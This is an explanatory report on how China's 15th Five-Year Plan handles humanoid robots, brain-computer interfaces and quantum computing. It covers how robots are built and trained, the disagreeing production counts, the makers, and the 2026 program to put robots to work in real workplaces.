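# Humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and quantum computing in China's 15th Five-Year Plan

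## What the plan says and how far it binds anyone

China has used five-year plans since 1953. The early plans followed the Soviet model and set output for factories. Today's plans set priorities, list large projects, give a few dozen figures for areas such as schooling, pollution and power supply, and leave most decisions about what to make to firms. The fifteenth plan, formally the Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development, covers 2026 to 2030. It has 62 chapters and 23 boxes, on subjects ranging from fusion power to funeral homes.

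Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a humanoid robot, which has a roughly human form so that it can work in places and with tools made for people. A brain-computer interface records brain signals and turns them into commands for a device, or stimulates the brain. A quantum computer calculates using the quantum states of units called qubits. A fault-tolerant quantum computer would correct its own errors fast enough to run long calculations reliably.

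The plan gives some basis for saying that China has set targets for global leadership in humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and quantum computing, and will use robots to make up for an aging workforce, but every part of that summary overstates the text. The differences matter to anyone who wants to judge, by 2030, whether the plan has worked.

### How a five-year plan takes effect

The Communist Party took the first step in the planning process when its Central Committee adopted recommendations for the plan on 23 October 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, has an English version titled *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*. CSET describes the document as highly authoritative but also as a long list of often unrelated priorities, which suggests the final plan may be one too.

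The government then wrote the longer Outline on that basis and submitted a draft to the National People's Congress, China's parliament, on 5 March 2026. The newspaper Guanhai (2026) printed a condensed text the next day. NPC Observer (2026), a website that follows the parliament, hosts a copy of the draft with a notice that the version passed and published by the state news agency Xinhua prevails. The deputies adopted the plan on 12 March, so the authoritative wording is the Chinese text in the parliament's gazette, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (National People's Congress, 2026).

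Adoption starts another round of planning. Under Chapter 62, the last in the document, central ministries write national plans for particular fields, and provinces write their own and send them to the central planning agency, which checks that they fit. Every ministry and region has to produce work arrangements specific enough for someone to carry out and assess. The plan's main indicators also go into annual plans, of which there is already one for 2026: the NDRC's *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026), which that planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, presented to the same session of parliament. (The drafters seem to know the weakness of this system. The same chapter has an instruction to cut the number of plans and to prevent ones that have no effect.)

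The Outline sits below a Party document and above many ministry and provincial documents. If it doesn't give a figure for something, a ministry may still set one.

The plan binds firms more loosely. According to the preamble, it explains the state's strategic intentions, sets priorities for government work, and guides and regulates how others in society behave. In practice, much of this guidance comes from people reading the plan. Hubei Daily (2026), a provincial newspaper, published the text on 14 March. Six days later, an electronics-industry paper ran CENA's *“十五五”规划纲要中的半导体蓝图* (2026), a selection of the passages on chips and components for companies to study.

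### Emerging industries and industries of the future

Chapter 5 divides new industries into two groups, and the technologies here do not all fall in the same one.

The emerging industries already have sizable markets. The plan lists next-generation information technology, new energy, new materials, connected electric vehicles, robotics, biomedicine, high-end equipment and aerospace. It also backs the "low-altitude economy", meaning commercial use of drones and other low-flying aircraft. The government wants these industries to expand faster, so it promises large demonstration programs for new products and more places to try them out.

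The plan's industries of the future are quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion power, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI and 6G mobile networks. The plan aims for them to become new sources of growth but gives no year. The work it describes is much more tentative. It consists of exploring different technical routes, typical uses, workable business models and market rules, with research institutes, centers for testing concepts, and some arrangement for sharing the financial risk. The search for workable business models implies that nobody has a settled one yet. The plan also allows the government to change the list.

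Robotics is thus among the emerging industries to be scaled up, while embodied AI is in the group still under exploration. A factory welding arm clearly belongs in the first group. A humanoid robot belongs in both, because suppliers already make its motors and gears in volume but the software it depends on is not yet mature. The plan mentions humanoids by name once, under embodied AI.

### The passages on the three technologies

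The details are in the boxes, and their English wording needs some care. At least two translations of the whole document exist. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* comes from a technical-assistance project on Chinese legal reform. Sinocism's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* is a bilingual version that the newsletter produced with an AI agent, apparently from the March draft. Both are useful but contain errors. The opening sentence of the Sinocism version includes "Outline of Long-Term Goals to 2035", a phrase from the previous plan's title that is absent from the Chinese text of this one. EUCLERA's table of indicators overstates China's energy production capacity tenfold because the translator rendered the Chinese unit, a hundred million tonnes, as billions.

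**Embodied AI** has an entry in Box 3, a list of ten new industries. The entry seems to list what does not yet work well enough. The state will coordinate the siting of training grounds for robots, combine training in simulation with training in the real world, support research on "physical AI", and develop models that join what the Chinese calls the cerebrum and the cerebellum. (Chinese roboticists use these words for the software that plans a task and the software that controls movement. EUCLERA's literal translation, "large-brain/small-brain", does not make this clear.) The entry then covers the robot's body and core components, and finally humanoids and robots of other shapes. EUCLERA says the state will speed up the "commercialization" of these robots, but the Chinese phrase, *yingyong luodi*, means getting something into actual use. A robot that a city government borrows to direct visitors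 at a museum would count even if nobody made money on it, so the Chinese goal is easier to meet than the English one.

**Brain-computer interfaces** have their own entry in the same box. The technical work covers new electrodes, dedicated chips, algorithms for encoding and decoding signals, and databases of Chinese-language material, presumably so that devices can decode speech in Chinese. The listed uses are diagnosing and treating brain disease, rehabilitating movement, and monitoring health. All are medical or close to it, and the entry doesn't mention improving the abilities of healthy people. A neighboring entry on advanced medical devices includes implants that stimulate nerves, so a company that makes a brain implant could claim support under either heading.

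**Quantum technology** comes first in Chapter 5's list of industries of the future, but it is missing from Box 3. It appears in Box 8, on frontier science, alongside fusion experiments, a deep-sea station and a lunar research base. Box 8 sets three tasks: building a quantum communication network that links satellites and the ground, making breakthroughs in precision measurement, and developing two kinds of quantum computer. One is a fault-tolerant universal machine, able in principle to run any quantum algorithm. The other is a scalable specialized machine for a narrower class of problems. The placement suggests that the government still sees quantum computing mainly as research, whatever it hopes for later.

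The fault-tolerant quantum computer is the most definite commitment in these passages, because people can check whether it has been built, while a ministry can report every year that it has met the goal to "accelerate the upgrading of humanoid robots". But the entry for the computer gives no number of qubits or error rate, and its only deadline is the end of the plan.

### The sentence on labor shortages

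The proposal to use robots where workers are scarce takes up half a sentence in Box 10, which covers AI Plus, the national initiative to apply AI across industry, services, public life and government. The box has six headings: science, industry, consumption, people's well-being, governance and global cooperation. The proposal comes last under well-being, after AI tutors, health assistants, tools for culture and tourism, and smarter homes. The sentence begins with exploring new ways for people and machines to work together and ends, in EUCLERA's English translation, with "embodied intelligence being deployed in sectors facing labor shortages or high-risk working ...".

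Two words in the translation, "sectors" and "deployed", are stronger than the Chinese. The original of "sectors" is *gangwei*, which means a post or position, so the labor shortage could be in something as narrow as the night shift on one paint line rather than in all of farming or nursing. The Chinese verb means to promote the use of something, which commits the government to less than "deployed" suggests.

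The sentence also gives dangerous work equal standing with labour shortages, so a robot that inspects a leaking chemical tank satisfies it as well as one that fills a vacancy. The proposal does not name any occupations, define a shortage or give a number of machines. It is not listed under the industry heading of the same box, where one might expect it. That entry covers AI in design, testing and production, as well as smart devices and software agents in services, but does not mention robots.

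Does the plan anywhere present robots as an answer to aging? The word for robot occurs five times in the full Chinese text:

- robotics, in the list of emerging industries in Chapter 5;
- humanoid robots, in the embodied AI entry of Box 3;
- surgical robots, in the entry on medical devices in the same box;
- intelligent robots as consumer products, beside AI phones and computers, in Box 10;
- intelligent robots as part of public-safety systems, also in Box 10.

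None of these is about old people or a shrinking workforce. The term "embodied AI" appears in only one other chapter, on algorithms, also in the context of research.

Chapter 40, on population aging, covers care beds, insurance, pension-related matters such as a later retirement age, and jobs for older people. An accompanying box proposes smart service systems, smart assistive devices, and smart fire and security systems for care institutions able to use them. Chapter 13 adds digital technology for the care of elderly and disabled people, which it lists with medical insurance and health management. Neither passage mentions robots, but a care robot could pass as an assistive device, and an official who wanted to fund one could cite either passage.

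Chapter 1 of the plan says that changes in the structure of the population raise new issues for the economy and for social governance. Translations differ in how alarmed this sounds. EUCLERA has "new challenges", Sinocism has "new questions", and CSET, for a matching line in the Party's proposal, has "new problems". The Chinese word, *keti*, is a researcher's term for a topic or problem to work on, so "questions" is probably closest. In any of these translations, the plan does not link aging to robots. That link is an inference, though it may be a good one, since a shrinking workforce is an obvious reason for posts to go unfilled.

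### Where "global leadership" comes from

The idea that China aims to lead the world in these fields comes from Chapter 3, on the main objectives. One objective is greater self-reliance in science and technology, including a clear increase in the number of fields in which China runs level with others or ahead of them. EUCLERA translates this as "securing a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields". The translator added "globally", though the addition is natural, and "co-leading" is a little stronger than the Chinese term, a running metaphor that means to run side by side.

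The plan does not name the fields this objective covers or state how many China leads now. The objective therefore does not commit the government to first place in robots, brain implants or any other particular field. It could still count as met if Chinese firms pulled ahead in batteries and drugs while their quantum computers fell behind.

The plan uses more combative language elsewhere. Part Three, on science and technology, calls for seizing the *zhigaodian*, or commanding heights, of technological development, and Chapter 13, on AI, calls for seizing those of AI's use in industry. EUCLERA translates the same Chinese phrase as "a dominant position" in the first passage and "strategic advantages" in the second, so an English reader would think the government much more ambitious about technology in general than about AI. It is reasonable to conclude that Beijing wants to be ahead in applying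 AI, robots included. But "commanding heights" is a slogan, and no one can check in 2030 whether China has achieved it.

### Targets, expectations and who has to meet them

Box 1 of the plan lists twenty main indicators for 2030. Eight are binding, which means the government must meet them, and twelve are anticipatory, which means the government expects the economy to reach them. None of the twenty measures the number of robots, implants or qubits. The table shows all eight binding indicators and the three anticipatory ones listed under innovation.

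| Indicator | 2025 | 2030 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average schooling of the working-age population | 11.3 years | 11.7 years | Binding |
| Cut in carbon dioxide per unit of GDP, over five years | 17.7% | 17% | Binding |
| Non-fossil share of energy use | 21.7% | 25% | Binding |
| Fine particles in city air, micrograms per cubic meter | 28 | under 27 | Binding |
| Share of surface water of good quality | 80% | 85% | Binding |
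| Forest cover | 25.1% (2024) | 25.8% | Binding |
| Grain production capacity | 695 million tonnes | about 725 million tonnes | Binding |
| Energy production capacity, in coal equivalent | 5.13 billion tonnes | 5.8 billion tonnes | Binding |
| Yearly growth in research and development spending | 9.1% | above 7% on average | Anticipatory |
| High-value invention patents per 10,000 people | 16 | above 22 | Anticipatory |
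| Core digital industries as a share of GDP | 10.5% (2024) | 12.5% | Anticipatory |

The government has bound itself to deliver schooling, cleaner air and water, lower carbon intensity, forests, food and fuel. The last three rows are the most closely related to the technologies in this report, but the connection is not very close.

Growth of 7% a year in research spending, after inflation, would raise the total by about 40% over five years. China spent 2.8% of its GDP on research and development in 2025, and GDP was about 140 trillion yuan, so the total would rise from roughly 3.9 trillion yuan to 5.5 trillion in 2025 prices. That growth would be slower than in 2025, and the total covers every laboratory and company in the country, with no share set aside for robots or quantum computers. The digital figure is just as broad. Core digital industries could reach 12.5% of GDP through chips, software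 and telecommunications alone, without any sales of humanoid robots.

The plan calls for 500,000 base stations for an upgraded form of 5G, about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power in operation, and 200 training centers for fields such as chips, AI and the low-altitude economy. The drafters set these numerical targets where they knew what they wanted and roughly how to build it. For robots, brain-computer interfaces and quantum computers, the plan lists technical problems and uses instead. That fits with the cautious language about industries of the future in Chapter 5. It is also probably sensible, because a 2030 quota for humanoid robots would mostly lead manufacturers to build them whether or not anyone had work for them.

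Chapter 62 gives officials different duties for the two kinds of indicator. They have to divide up responsibility for the binding indicators, and for tasks in public services, the environment and security, and see that each part gets done. For the anticipatory indicators and the development of industries, they have the softer duty of creating good conditions through policy, institutions and law. Robots and brain-computer interfaces, as industries, clearly fall under this softer duty. Quantum computing is harder to place because the chapter does not assign scientific research to either category.

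Although the plan's force is soft, funding and supervision back it up. Central budget money is to go first to the plan's major tasks and projects, and financial policy is to support the fields it favors. Ministries and regions report to the Party leadership on how they are carrying out the plan, and auditors and the Party's discipline inspectors help supervise them. The plan is evaluated halfway through and again at the end, and the midterm evaluation goes to the parliament's standing committee once the Party leadership has agreed. To change the plan, the government must propose the revision, get the Party leadership's consent and submit it to the same committee.

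All of these duties fall on officials. A ministry that did nothing about embodied AI for five years would have to explain why. If a robot maker sold nothing in that time, the company would not have broken any obligation under the plan, and neither would the ministry if it could show that it had tried to create the right conditions.

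## How China's humanoid robots are built, trained and produced

Chinese firms were already making humanoid robots before the plan. AgiBot, a Shanghai startup, and Unitree, a Hangzhou company that began with robot dogs, each shipped more than 5,000 in 2025. China made over 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which steers policy for the industry. Market researchers find roughly half that number, and the gap is hard to explain.

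The robots can run, dance and recover from a shove. They are much worse at using their hands, which probably explains why the plan's entry on embodied AI puts training and software ahead of the robot's body.

### The machine

Actuators move a humanoid's joints, as muscles do in a person. A typical actuator has an electric motor, a gearbox (or reducer) that lowers the motor's speed and increases its turning force, an encoder that measures the joint's angle, and a circuit board that controls the current. Some designers use a planetary roller screw where a limb has to push hard in a straight line, as at the knee of a large robot. The screw is a threaded shaft surrounded by smaller threaded rollers, and it converts the motor's rotation into linear motion.

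Each independent movement of a joint counts as one degree of freedom. Unitree's G1, which is about 1.3 meters tall, has 23 to 43 degrees of freedom depending on the version, and most of the difference is in the hands. A good hand needs a dozen or so small motors in or near a palm-sized space, and it must be strong enough to hold a tool and tough enough to survive knocks. Many robots instead have simple grippers or rubber fists, which are enough for a robot that only dances.

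For balance, the robot relies mainly on its encoders and on an inertial sensor that measures tilt and acceleration, all of which are cheap and mature. It sees its surroundings with cameras and sometimes a laser scanner. To handle objects, it also needs a sense of touch, but fingertip sensors are still expensive and fragile. Battery life also limits how long the robot can work. A G1 runs for about two hours on a charge, a quarter of a working shift. To work around this limit, the Shenzhen company UBTech designed its Walker S2 to change its own battery.

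Some robots called humanoids have wheels instead of legs. Galbot, a Beijing company, sells robots with two arms on a wheeled base, which is cheaper than legs and steadier on a flat floor. Some market researchers count these robots as humanoids, which affects the totals below.

Chinese engineers divide the software into a large brain and a small brain, which the plan calls the "cerebrum" and "cerebellum". The large brain is usually a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into an action. When someone tells the robot to put a red cup on a tray, the large brain finds both objects, plans the steps (reach, grip, lift, carry, release) and sets a target position for the hand, typically a few times a second. The small brain converts each target into motor commands, hundreds of times a second, while shifting the robot's weight to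 keep it upright.

This split can delay the robot's reactions. If a cup starts to slip, the signal reaches the small brain first, but only the large brain represents the cup, and it may not react until the cup is on the floor. Joining the two, as the plan proposes, would let engineers train planning and movement together. One current approach adds a world model, a network that predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given action. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) credits this combination with steadier behavior in changing surroundings, but gives no test results. Chip designers are working on the same problem. New products at the World Robot Conference in August 2026 included "brain-cerebellum fusion chips", according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026).

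Engineers can test a separate balance controller on its own and keep it running when the planner fails, which is harder in a joined system that uses one large network.

### How a robot learns

Training in manual tasks usually starts with teleoperation. A person wearing a headset and motion-tracking gloves, or holding a copy of the robot's arms, steers the robot through a task while a computer records the images, joint angles and forces. The operator repeats the task many times with the objects in different places. A neural network then learns to predict the operator's next action from the camera images and sensor readings.

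Imitation of this kind is fragile because errors build up. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 20-step task only about 82% of the time. A small mistake can also put the robot in a situation that no operator recorded, where the next mistake is more likely. Good operators therefore also record recoveries, such as picking up a dropped part.

For walking and running, engineers rely more on simulation. Thousands of copies of a virtual robot practice at once, and a program gives each copy points for moving at the right speed and takes points away for wasting energy or falling. Over millions of attempts, the network learns movements that score well, a process called reinforcement learning. This method requires only computing and time to write the simulator.

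Transferring the network to a real robot is the hard part because no simulator exactly reproduces friction, motor delays or gearbox wear. Engineers vary these properties at random during training so that the network learns movements that work across the whole range. They then test the network on a real robot, often suspended from a safety frame, and use the failures to correct the simulator or train the network further.

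The method works much better for legs than for hands, because a foot on a floor is fairly simple to simulate, while a finger pushing a cable into a socket or folding a shirt is not. This helps explain why robots that can run fast still find simple manual work difficult. China Daily's *Robotics boom fueling nation's tech ambitions* (2026) reports from the Beijing conference that a Unitree robot can reach 10 meters a second, close to the speed of an elite sprinter.

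### Scarce data and the training grounds

The developers of language models could start with text that people had already written. Nobody had a comparable store of recordings showing what a robot's joints and fingers do while it works, so companies have to make them, one hour of operator time for each hour of data. A center with 100 robots, each working eight hours a day for 250 days, would produce 200,000 hours a year. That sounds like a lot, but YouTube's users upload that much video in about seven hours. (Researchers do train robots on videos of people, but a video doesn't record how hard someone gripped a jar.)

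The recordings are also hard to share. Two robots with different arm lengths and joints need different commands to pick up the same box, so data from one maker's machine is only partly useful to another. This is less of a problem for cars, and car companies can collect data from customers who are driving anyway. Few customers have regular work for humanoids, so the makers lack the data that would make the robots good enough to attract more of them.

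The state's training grounds are a way around this. Government pays for space, robots and operators before there is a market, and several makers can use the results. In an early example, the National and Local Co-Built Humanoid Robotics Innovation Center in Shanghai signed agreements with technology companies and laboratories in July 2025 to cooperate on training grounds, according to China Daily's *Shanghai robotics innovation center signs training agreements with tech companies* (2025). The plan's promise to coordinate where such sites go suggests that officials worry every city will want its own. Pooling data will help only if the centers also agree on how to record and label it.

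The centers also buy robots, so some of the industry's sales are of machines used to produce training data. Leju Robotics, the fifth-largest maker by Counterpoint Research's count, has placed its robots in several centers.

### What the 40,000 counts

In July 2026 a vice minister, Ke Jixin, told a meeting on standards that China had made about 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and over 40,000 in the first half of 2026, and was expected to make over 100,000 in 2026 as a whole (Liu, 2026, *人形机器人将迎产业化关键节点 预计全年产量超过10万台*). On 19 October Wei Wei, who heads MIIT's science and technology department, said that China had developed more than 400 humanoid models by the end of June and produced more than 40,000 units. Wei's statement, as reported in *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang, 2026), could be read as a count of every humanoid China had ever made, but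 Ke's figures show that the 40,000 covers only the first six months of 2026.

The figure would fit the independent data much better as a cumulative total. The market research firm IDC counted around 18,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), and nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. Together these make about 43,000. But Ke gave the two periods separately, and a forecast of 100,000 for the year would seem far too high if China had made only 20,000 by the end of June. MIIT's figures are probably for separate periods, as Ke said, and probably include more kinds of machine than IDC's do.

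One industry group, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, agrees with the ministry, putting shipments from China at over 40,000 for the half-year (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). Another, the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, puts them at over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*). The research firm Smart Analytics Global has the lowest count. ChinaTechNews reports the firm's total, and *Chinese humanoid robot makers hold 97% global shipments in H1* (Cheng, 2026) reports its figures for the two leading makers.

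| Who counted | What they counted, January to June 2026 | Total | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIIT | Production in China | over 40,000 | – | – |
| Committee of 100 | Shipments from China | over 40,000 | – | – |
| Scene Application Alliance | Shipments by Chinese makers | over 30,000 | – | – |
| IDC | Shipments worldwide | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 |
| Counterpoint | Shipments worldwide | over 22,000 | about 9,700 | over 7,000 |
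| Smart Analytics Global | Shipments worldwide | about 19,100 | about 8,400 | about 5,900 |

The two market leaders can't account for the gap. Even on the highest estimates, they shipped about 17,000 robots together, so if MIIT is right, other Chinese firms made some 23,000 in six months. Counterpoint finds only about 5,000 from all other makers in the world. Unsold stock, small educational robots and wheeled machines may explain some of the difference, but the published figures aren't detailed enough to show how much.

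Outside counts can also be too low. According to Unitree's listing prospectus, the company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215 (China Economic Net, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). The consultancy Omdia had put Unitree's shipments that year at 4,200, according to an earlier CGTN (2026) report, about a quarter below the prospectus figure. Omdia estimated worldwide shipments in 2025 at roughly 13,000, while IDC estimated 18,000.

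The latest data leave the disagreement unresolved. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). On that count, makers would have to ship about 62,000 robots in the last three months of the year to reach 100,000. Counterpoint forecasts just over 50,000 for all of 2026.

Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, according to IDC, and more than 97% according to Smart Analytics Global. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports IDC's figure for the share that went to Chinese customers. IDC's two percentages imply that Chinese firms sold at least 4,000 robots abroad.

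That leaves between 600 and 1,250 robots for all foreign makers, including the American companies Tesla and Figure AI. Shipment figures may understate how many robots these two make, because a company that keeps its robots for its own factories ships few. Shipment figures also don't measure how good the robots are.

### Makers, prices and a stock market debut

IDC's average robot price fell from around $37,000 in the first half of 2025 to just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, but not steadily. IDC's revenue and shipments for the whole of 2025 work out at about $24,000 a robot, so the average fell steeply in late 2025 and then rose again. The mix of large and small robots probably affects the average more than changes in what a given robot costs, so the figures are weaker evidence that robots are getting cheaper than Koetsier suggests.

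Unitree sells mostly small humanoids, and its main buyers are researchers and teachers. It launched the G1 in 2024 at 99,000 yuan and the still smaller R1 in 2025 at 39,900 yuan. UBTech took in about 820 million yuan in 2025 from 1,079 full-size robots and related services, an average of about 760,000 yuan (about $110,000) per robot. By the end of that year it could build more than 6,000 robots a year, several times what it sold, and it has since raised its 2026 shipment forecast for the Walker S series to 5,000.

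AgiBot makes both kinds and is growing fastest. According to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), its revenue was nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, compared with 1.05 billion in all of 2025, and it had built 20,000 robots in total by September. Many of its small robots go to companies that rent them out for shows.

Unitree listed on Shanghai's STAR Market on 19 August 2026. The shares, sold at about 151 yuan, reached 1,100 on the first day and closed at 845, which valued the company at 342 billion yuan. Global Times reports revenue of 1.8 billion yuan and profit of 387 million for the first nine months of the year. The closing valuation was therefore about 140 times annualized revenue. Unitree is profitable, which is unusual for a young robot company, but the price only makes sense if the market becomes far larger than it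 is now.

### Foreign parts

Before the humanoid boom, MIIT's 2021 plan for the robot industry already aimed to replace foreign suppliers of critical components, according to Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026). Humanoid makers have gained from this policy and from the electric-car industry, whose suppliers make similar motors, batteries and power electronics. Gasgoo's *116,000 New Enterprises Added in First Half* (2026) reports steady progress in sensors, reducers and planetary roller screws.

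The Committee of 100 overstates China's self-sufficiency in chips when it says that Chinese manufacturers now make everything from key chips to complete robots. Unitree fits the developer version of its G1 with a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American company Nvidia, and AgiBot's G2 uses Nvidia's newer Jetson Thor. The basic G1 walks without a Jetson because balance takes far less computing than a vision-language-action model. If the US government cut off these modules, Chinese robots could still walk, but their makers would have to find another computer for the large brain, the part that most needs to improve.

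Foreign makers also depend on China. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in April 2025 that Chinese export controls on the rare-earth magnets used in robots' motors had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot.

### The goals for 2025

MIIT had set its own goals for the industry in its 2023 guidelines, *人形机器人创新发展指导意见*. By 2025 the ministry wanted breakthroughs in the large brain, the small brain and the limbs, a secure supply of core parts, and batch production of robots at an advanced international level. It also wanted demonstrations in hazardous work, manufacturing and services, two or three companies with global influence, and two or three industrial clusters.

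China met the goals for production and companies. By every estimate it made thousands of robots in 2025, and AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech took the top three places in Omdia's world ranking. It also has the clusters, with Robohub describing research in Shanghai, hardware plants around the Yangtze delta and startups in Shenzhen. The supply of parts is secure, except for the computers.

The goal for breakthroughs has no test for success, so MIIT could declare it met at any time. Control of movement has clearly advanced, but the 2026 plan again calls for research on the large and small brains, which suggests that the government doesn't consider the work finished.

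### Too many makers?

In November 2025 Li Chao, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, said that China had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them startups or newcomers from other industries. Li warned that very similar products could crowd the market and squeeze out research, and promised rules for entering and leaving the industry. Such a warning was unusual from a planning agency that was about to include the technology in a five-year plan.

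Money has kept coming in since. Gasgoo puts investment in Chinese embodied AI at 93.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year before, and Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) counts 46 robotics-related companies waiting to list in Hong Kong. IDC's figure for worldwide humanoid sales in the same half-year is $740 million, or about 5 billion yuan. Embodied AI covers more than humanoids, but investors are still putting in many times what customers pay. (Gasgoo also has 116,000 new companies in the humanoid sector in six months. Nearly all of these must be suppliers, dealers, rental firms and companies that merely listed robots among their lines of business.)

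Most makers sell very few robots. The top five took 86% of shipments in the first half of 2026 by Counterpoint's count, which leaves about 3,000 robots for everyone else. Xinhua puts the number of makers in China at over 140. If the smaller ones had made all 3,000, they would have averaged a little over 20 each. The average would be higher on MIIT's count, but hardly high enough to keep 140 companies in business.

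Defenders of this crowding usually compare it to the early electric-car industry. Liu says that industry also began with scattered designs, high costs and skeptical customers, and grew strong through its supply chain, scale and government support. Many of its companies failed. Bloomberg counted about 500 electric-car makers in China in 2019 and about 100 in 2023. The survivors could hire the engineers and use the suppliers that the others had helped to pay for. Many attempts are better than a few when nobody knows which design will win, and the plan calls for exploring different technical routes.

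The comparison with electric cars is weakest on demand. People already knew what to do with a car, so makers only had to build a good electric one. Nobody has yet shown how many people would buy a humanoid at a price that covers its cost, and forecasts reflect that uncertainty. In April IDC expected shipments of more than 510,000 in 2030, according to its *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), and by September it expected more than 750,000.

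Having many companies also helps only if they try different things. Over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 still went to entertainment, research and data collection, and a maker can meet much of that demand with a small robot similar to its competitors'. Li's complaint about similar products therefore seems fair, but less urgent than the number of makers suggests, because AgiBot and Unitree already have about three-quarters of the market.

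### The draft standards

On 25 August 2026 MIIT published a draft guideline that calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies applying them. It gave the public until 23 September to comment. The standards would cover testing, key technologies, platforms, uses and safety (Xinhua, 2026, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*). Common interfaces would let a maker change suppliers without redesigning the robot. The draft also calls for a standard way to grade what a robot can do, which would help buyers choose among 400 models.

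Two other proposals could settle the argument over numbers. One would give each robot a unique identifier. The other would define a humanoid as a robot that has human-like form and capabilities and can perform complex tasks autonomously. Read strictly, this definition would exclude a robot that can only repeat a programmed dance or follow a remote control, and the official total might shrink a good deal. MIIT had not issued the final version by 19 October, when Wei said the ministry still planned to release it as the 2026 edition.

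## The 2026 program to put humanoid robots to work

Few humanoid robots yet do ordinary jobs. In June 2026, MIIT and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees the central government's companies, launched a program to change that by the end of the year. MIIT's science and technology department describes the aim in *实景实训推动人形机器人从“能用”跨越到“好用”* (2026) as a move from "kung fu mode" to "work mode".

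The official notice is softer than much of the press coverage, which reported an order to put 10,000 humanoids to work. Its firmest demands are that local governments and state firms open real workplaces to robots, and that the robots' performance there be measured. The measurement may matter more, because nearly all the performance figures so far come from companies that want to sell or showcase a robot.

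### What the notice requires

The full text is in iFeng's *工信部、国资委启动2026年度人形机器人与具身智能实景实训专项行动* (2026), a news site's copy of the ministry's own post. The two bodies addressed it to the industry departments of Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Shandong, Hubei, Hunan, Guangdong and Sichuan, and to "relevant" central state firms. Other places may join if they like. (The press reported the launch on 9 June. Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026) dates it to 3 June, so the notice probably existed for some days before the public saw it.)

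Each of the ten local governments must choose at least 20 workplaces in at least two of three fields: industry, services and "special" work, which mostly means dangerous work. Each participating state firm must choose at least ten in its own line of business. The list of suitable work includes manufacturing, testing, repair, warehousing, catering, retail, health care, elderly care, workplace safety, emergency rescue and disaster relief. A workplace can be as small as one station on a production line.

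For each workplace, the user and a robot maker (or a company that runs robots for others) form a consortium with software firms, parts suppliers and research institutes. The user opens the site, sets measurable goals and supplies data on how people do the job now. The maker adapts the robot to the site. The program encourages members to sign an agreement on who owns the resulting technology and how they will divide the gains. Members should change the site as little as possible and reuse existing equipment.

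The consortia also have to collect data. The two bodies want them to record and share workplace events that are hard to stage in a training center, such as a jammed part or a colleague walking into the robot's path. Sharing is subject to privacy and trade secrets, though, and companies could easily use that exception to withhold most of their data. A battery maker, for example, has little reason to let its competitors' robots learn from its production line.

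Local governments and firms had until 30 June to submit their plans and until 30 November to report results. The notice sets no penalty for missing a quota, but local governments and firms that do well can expect preference in later policies, standards and projects. The provinces and state firms are supposed to support the work with their own funds and awards. Xinhua also highlights insurance for humanoids and "humanoid robot as a service", under which a user leases the machine or pays according to the work it does. Both measures are meant to reassure buyers.

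### What the goal of 10,000 means

Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) reports a goal of more than 10,000 humanoids in commercial use by the end of 2026. Trivium China also describes the goal as 10,000 robots deployed by then. The Chinese phrase is vaguer. China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* accurately translates it as "ten-thousand-unit-scale deployment capacity", which officials could plausibly say they had built with far fewer than 10,000 robots at work.

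The robots need not be humanoids, either. The planning form, MIIT and SASAC's *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表* (2026), has boxes for robots on legs and on wheels, for four-legged robots, and for machines that resemble one or the other. Four-legged robots count toward the total that each applicant enters. Robot dogs already inspect power equipment in China, so a state firm could meet part of its quota with work it knows a robot can do.

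The other numerical goal is more than 100 "high-value" uses. The ten local governments alone must supply 200 workplaces, so the program could meet this goal even if nearly half of them produce no such use. By 19 October companies were testing or deploying robots in more than 300 priority settings, according to MIIT's Wei Wei in *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*. This suggests that the local governments and firms found enough workplaces, but the figure includes both sites where a robot does a job every day and sites where engineers are still trying to make it work.

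Ten thousand robots across 300 sites would average about 33 per site, but the sample entry on the planning form lists ten. If that is typical, the first round of sites would use about 3,000 robots, and users copying what worked would have to deploy the other 7,000 or so. The slogan for this step is "validate one, deploy a batch, drive a wider field".

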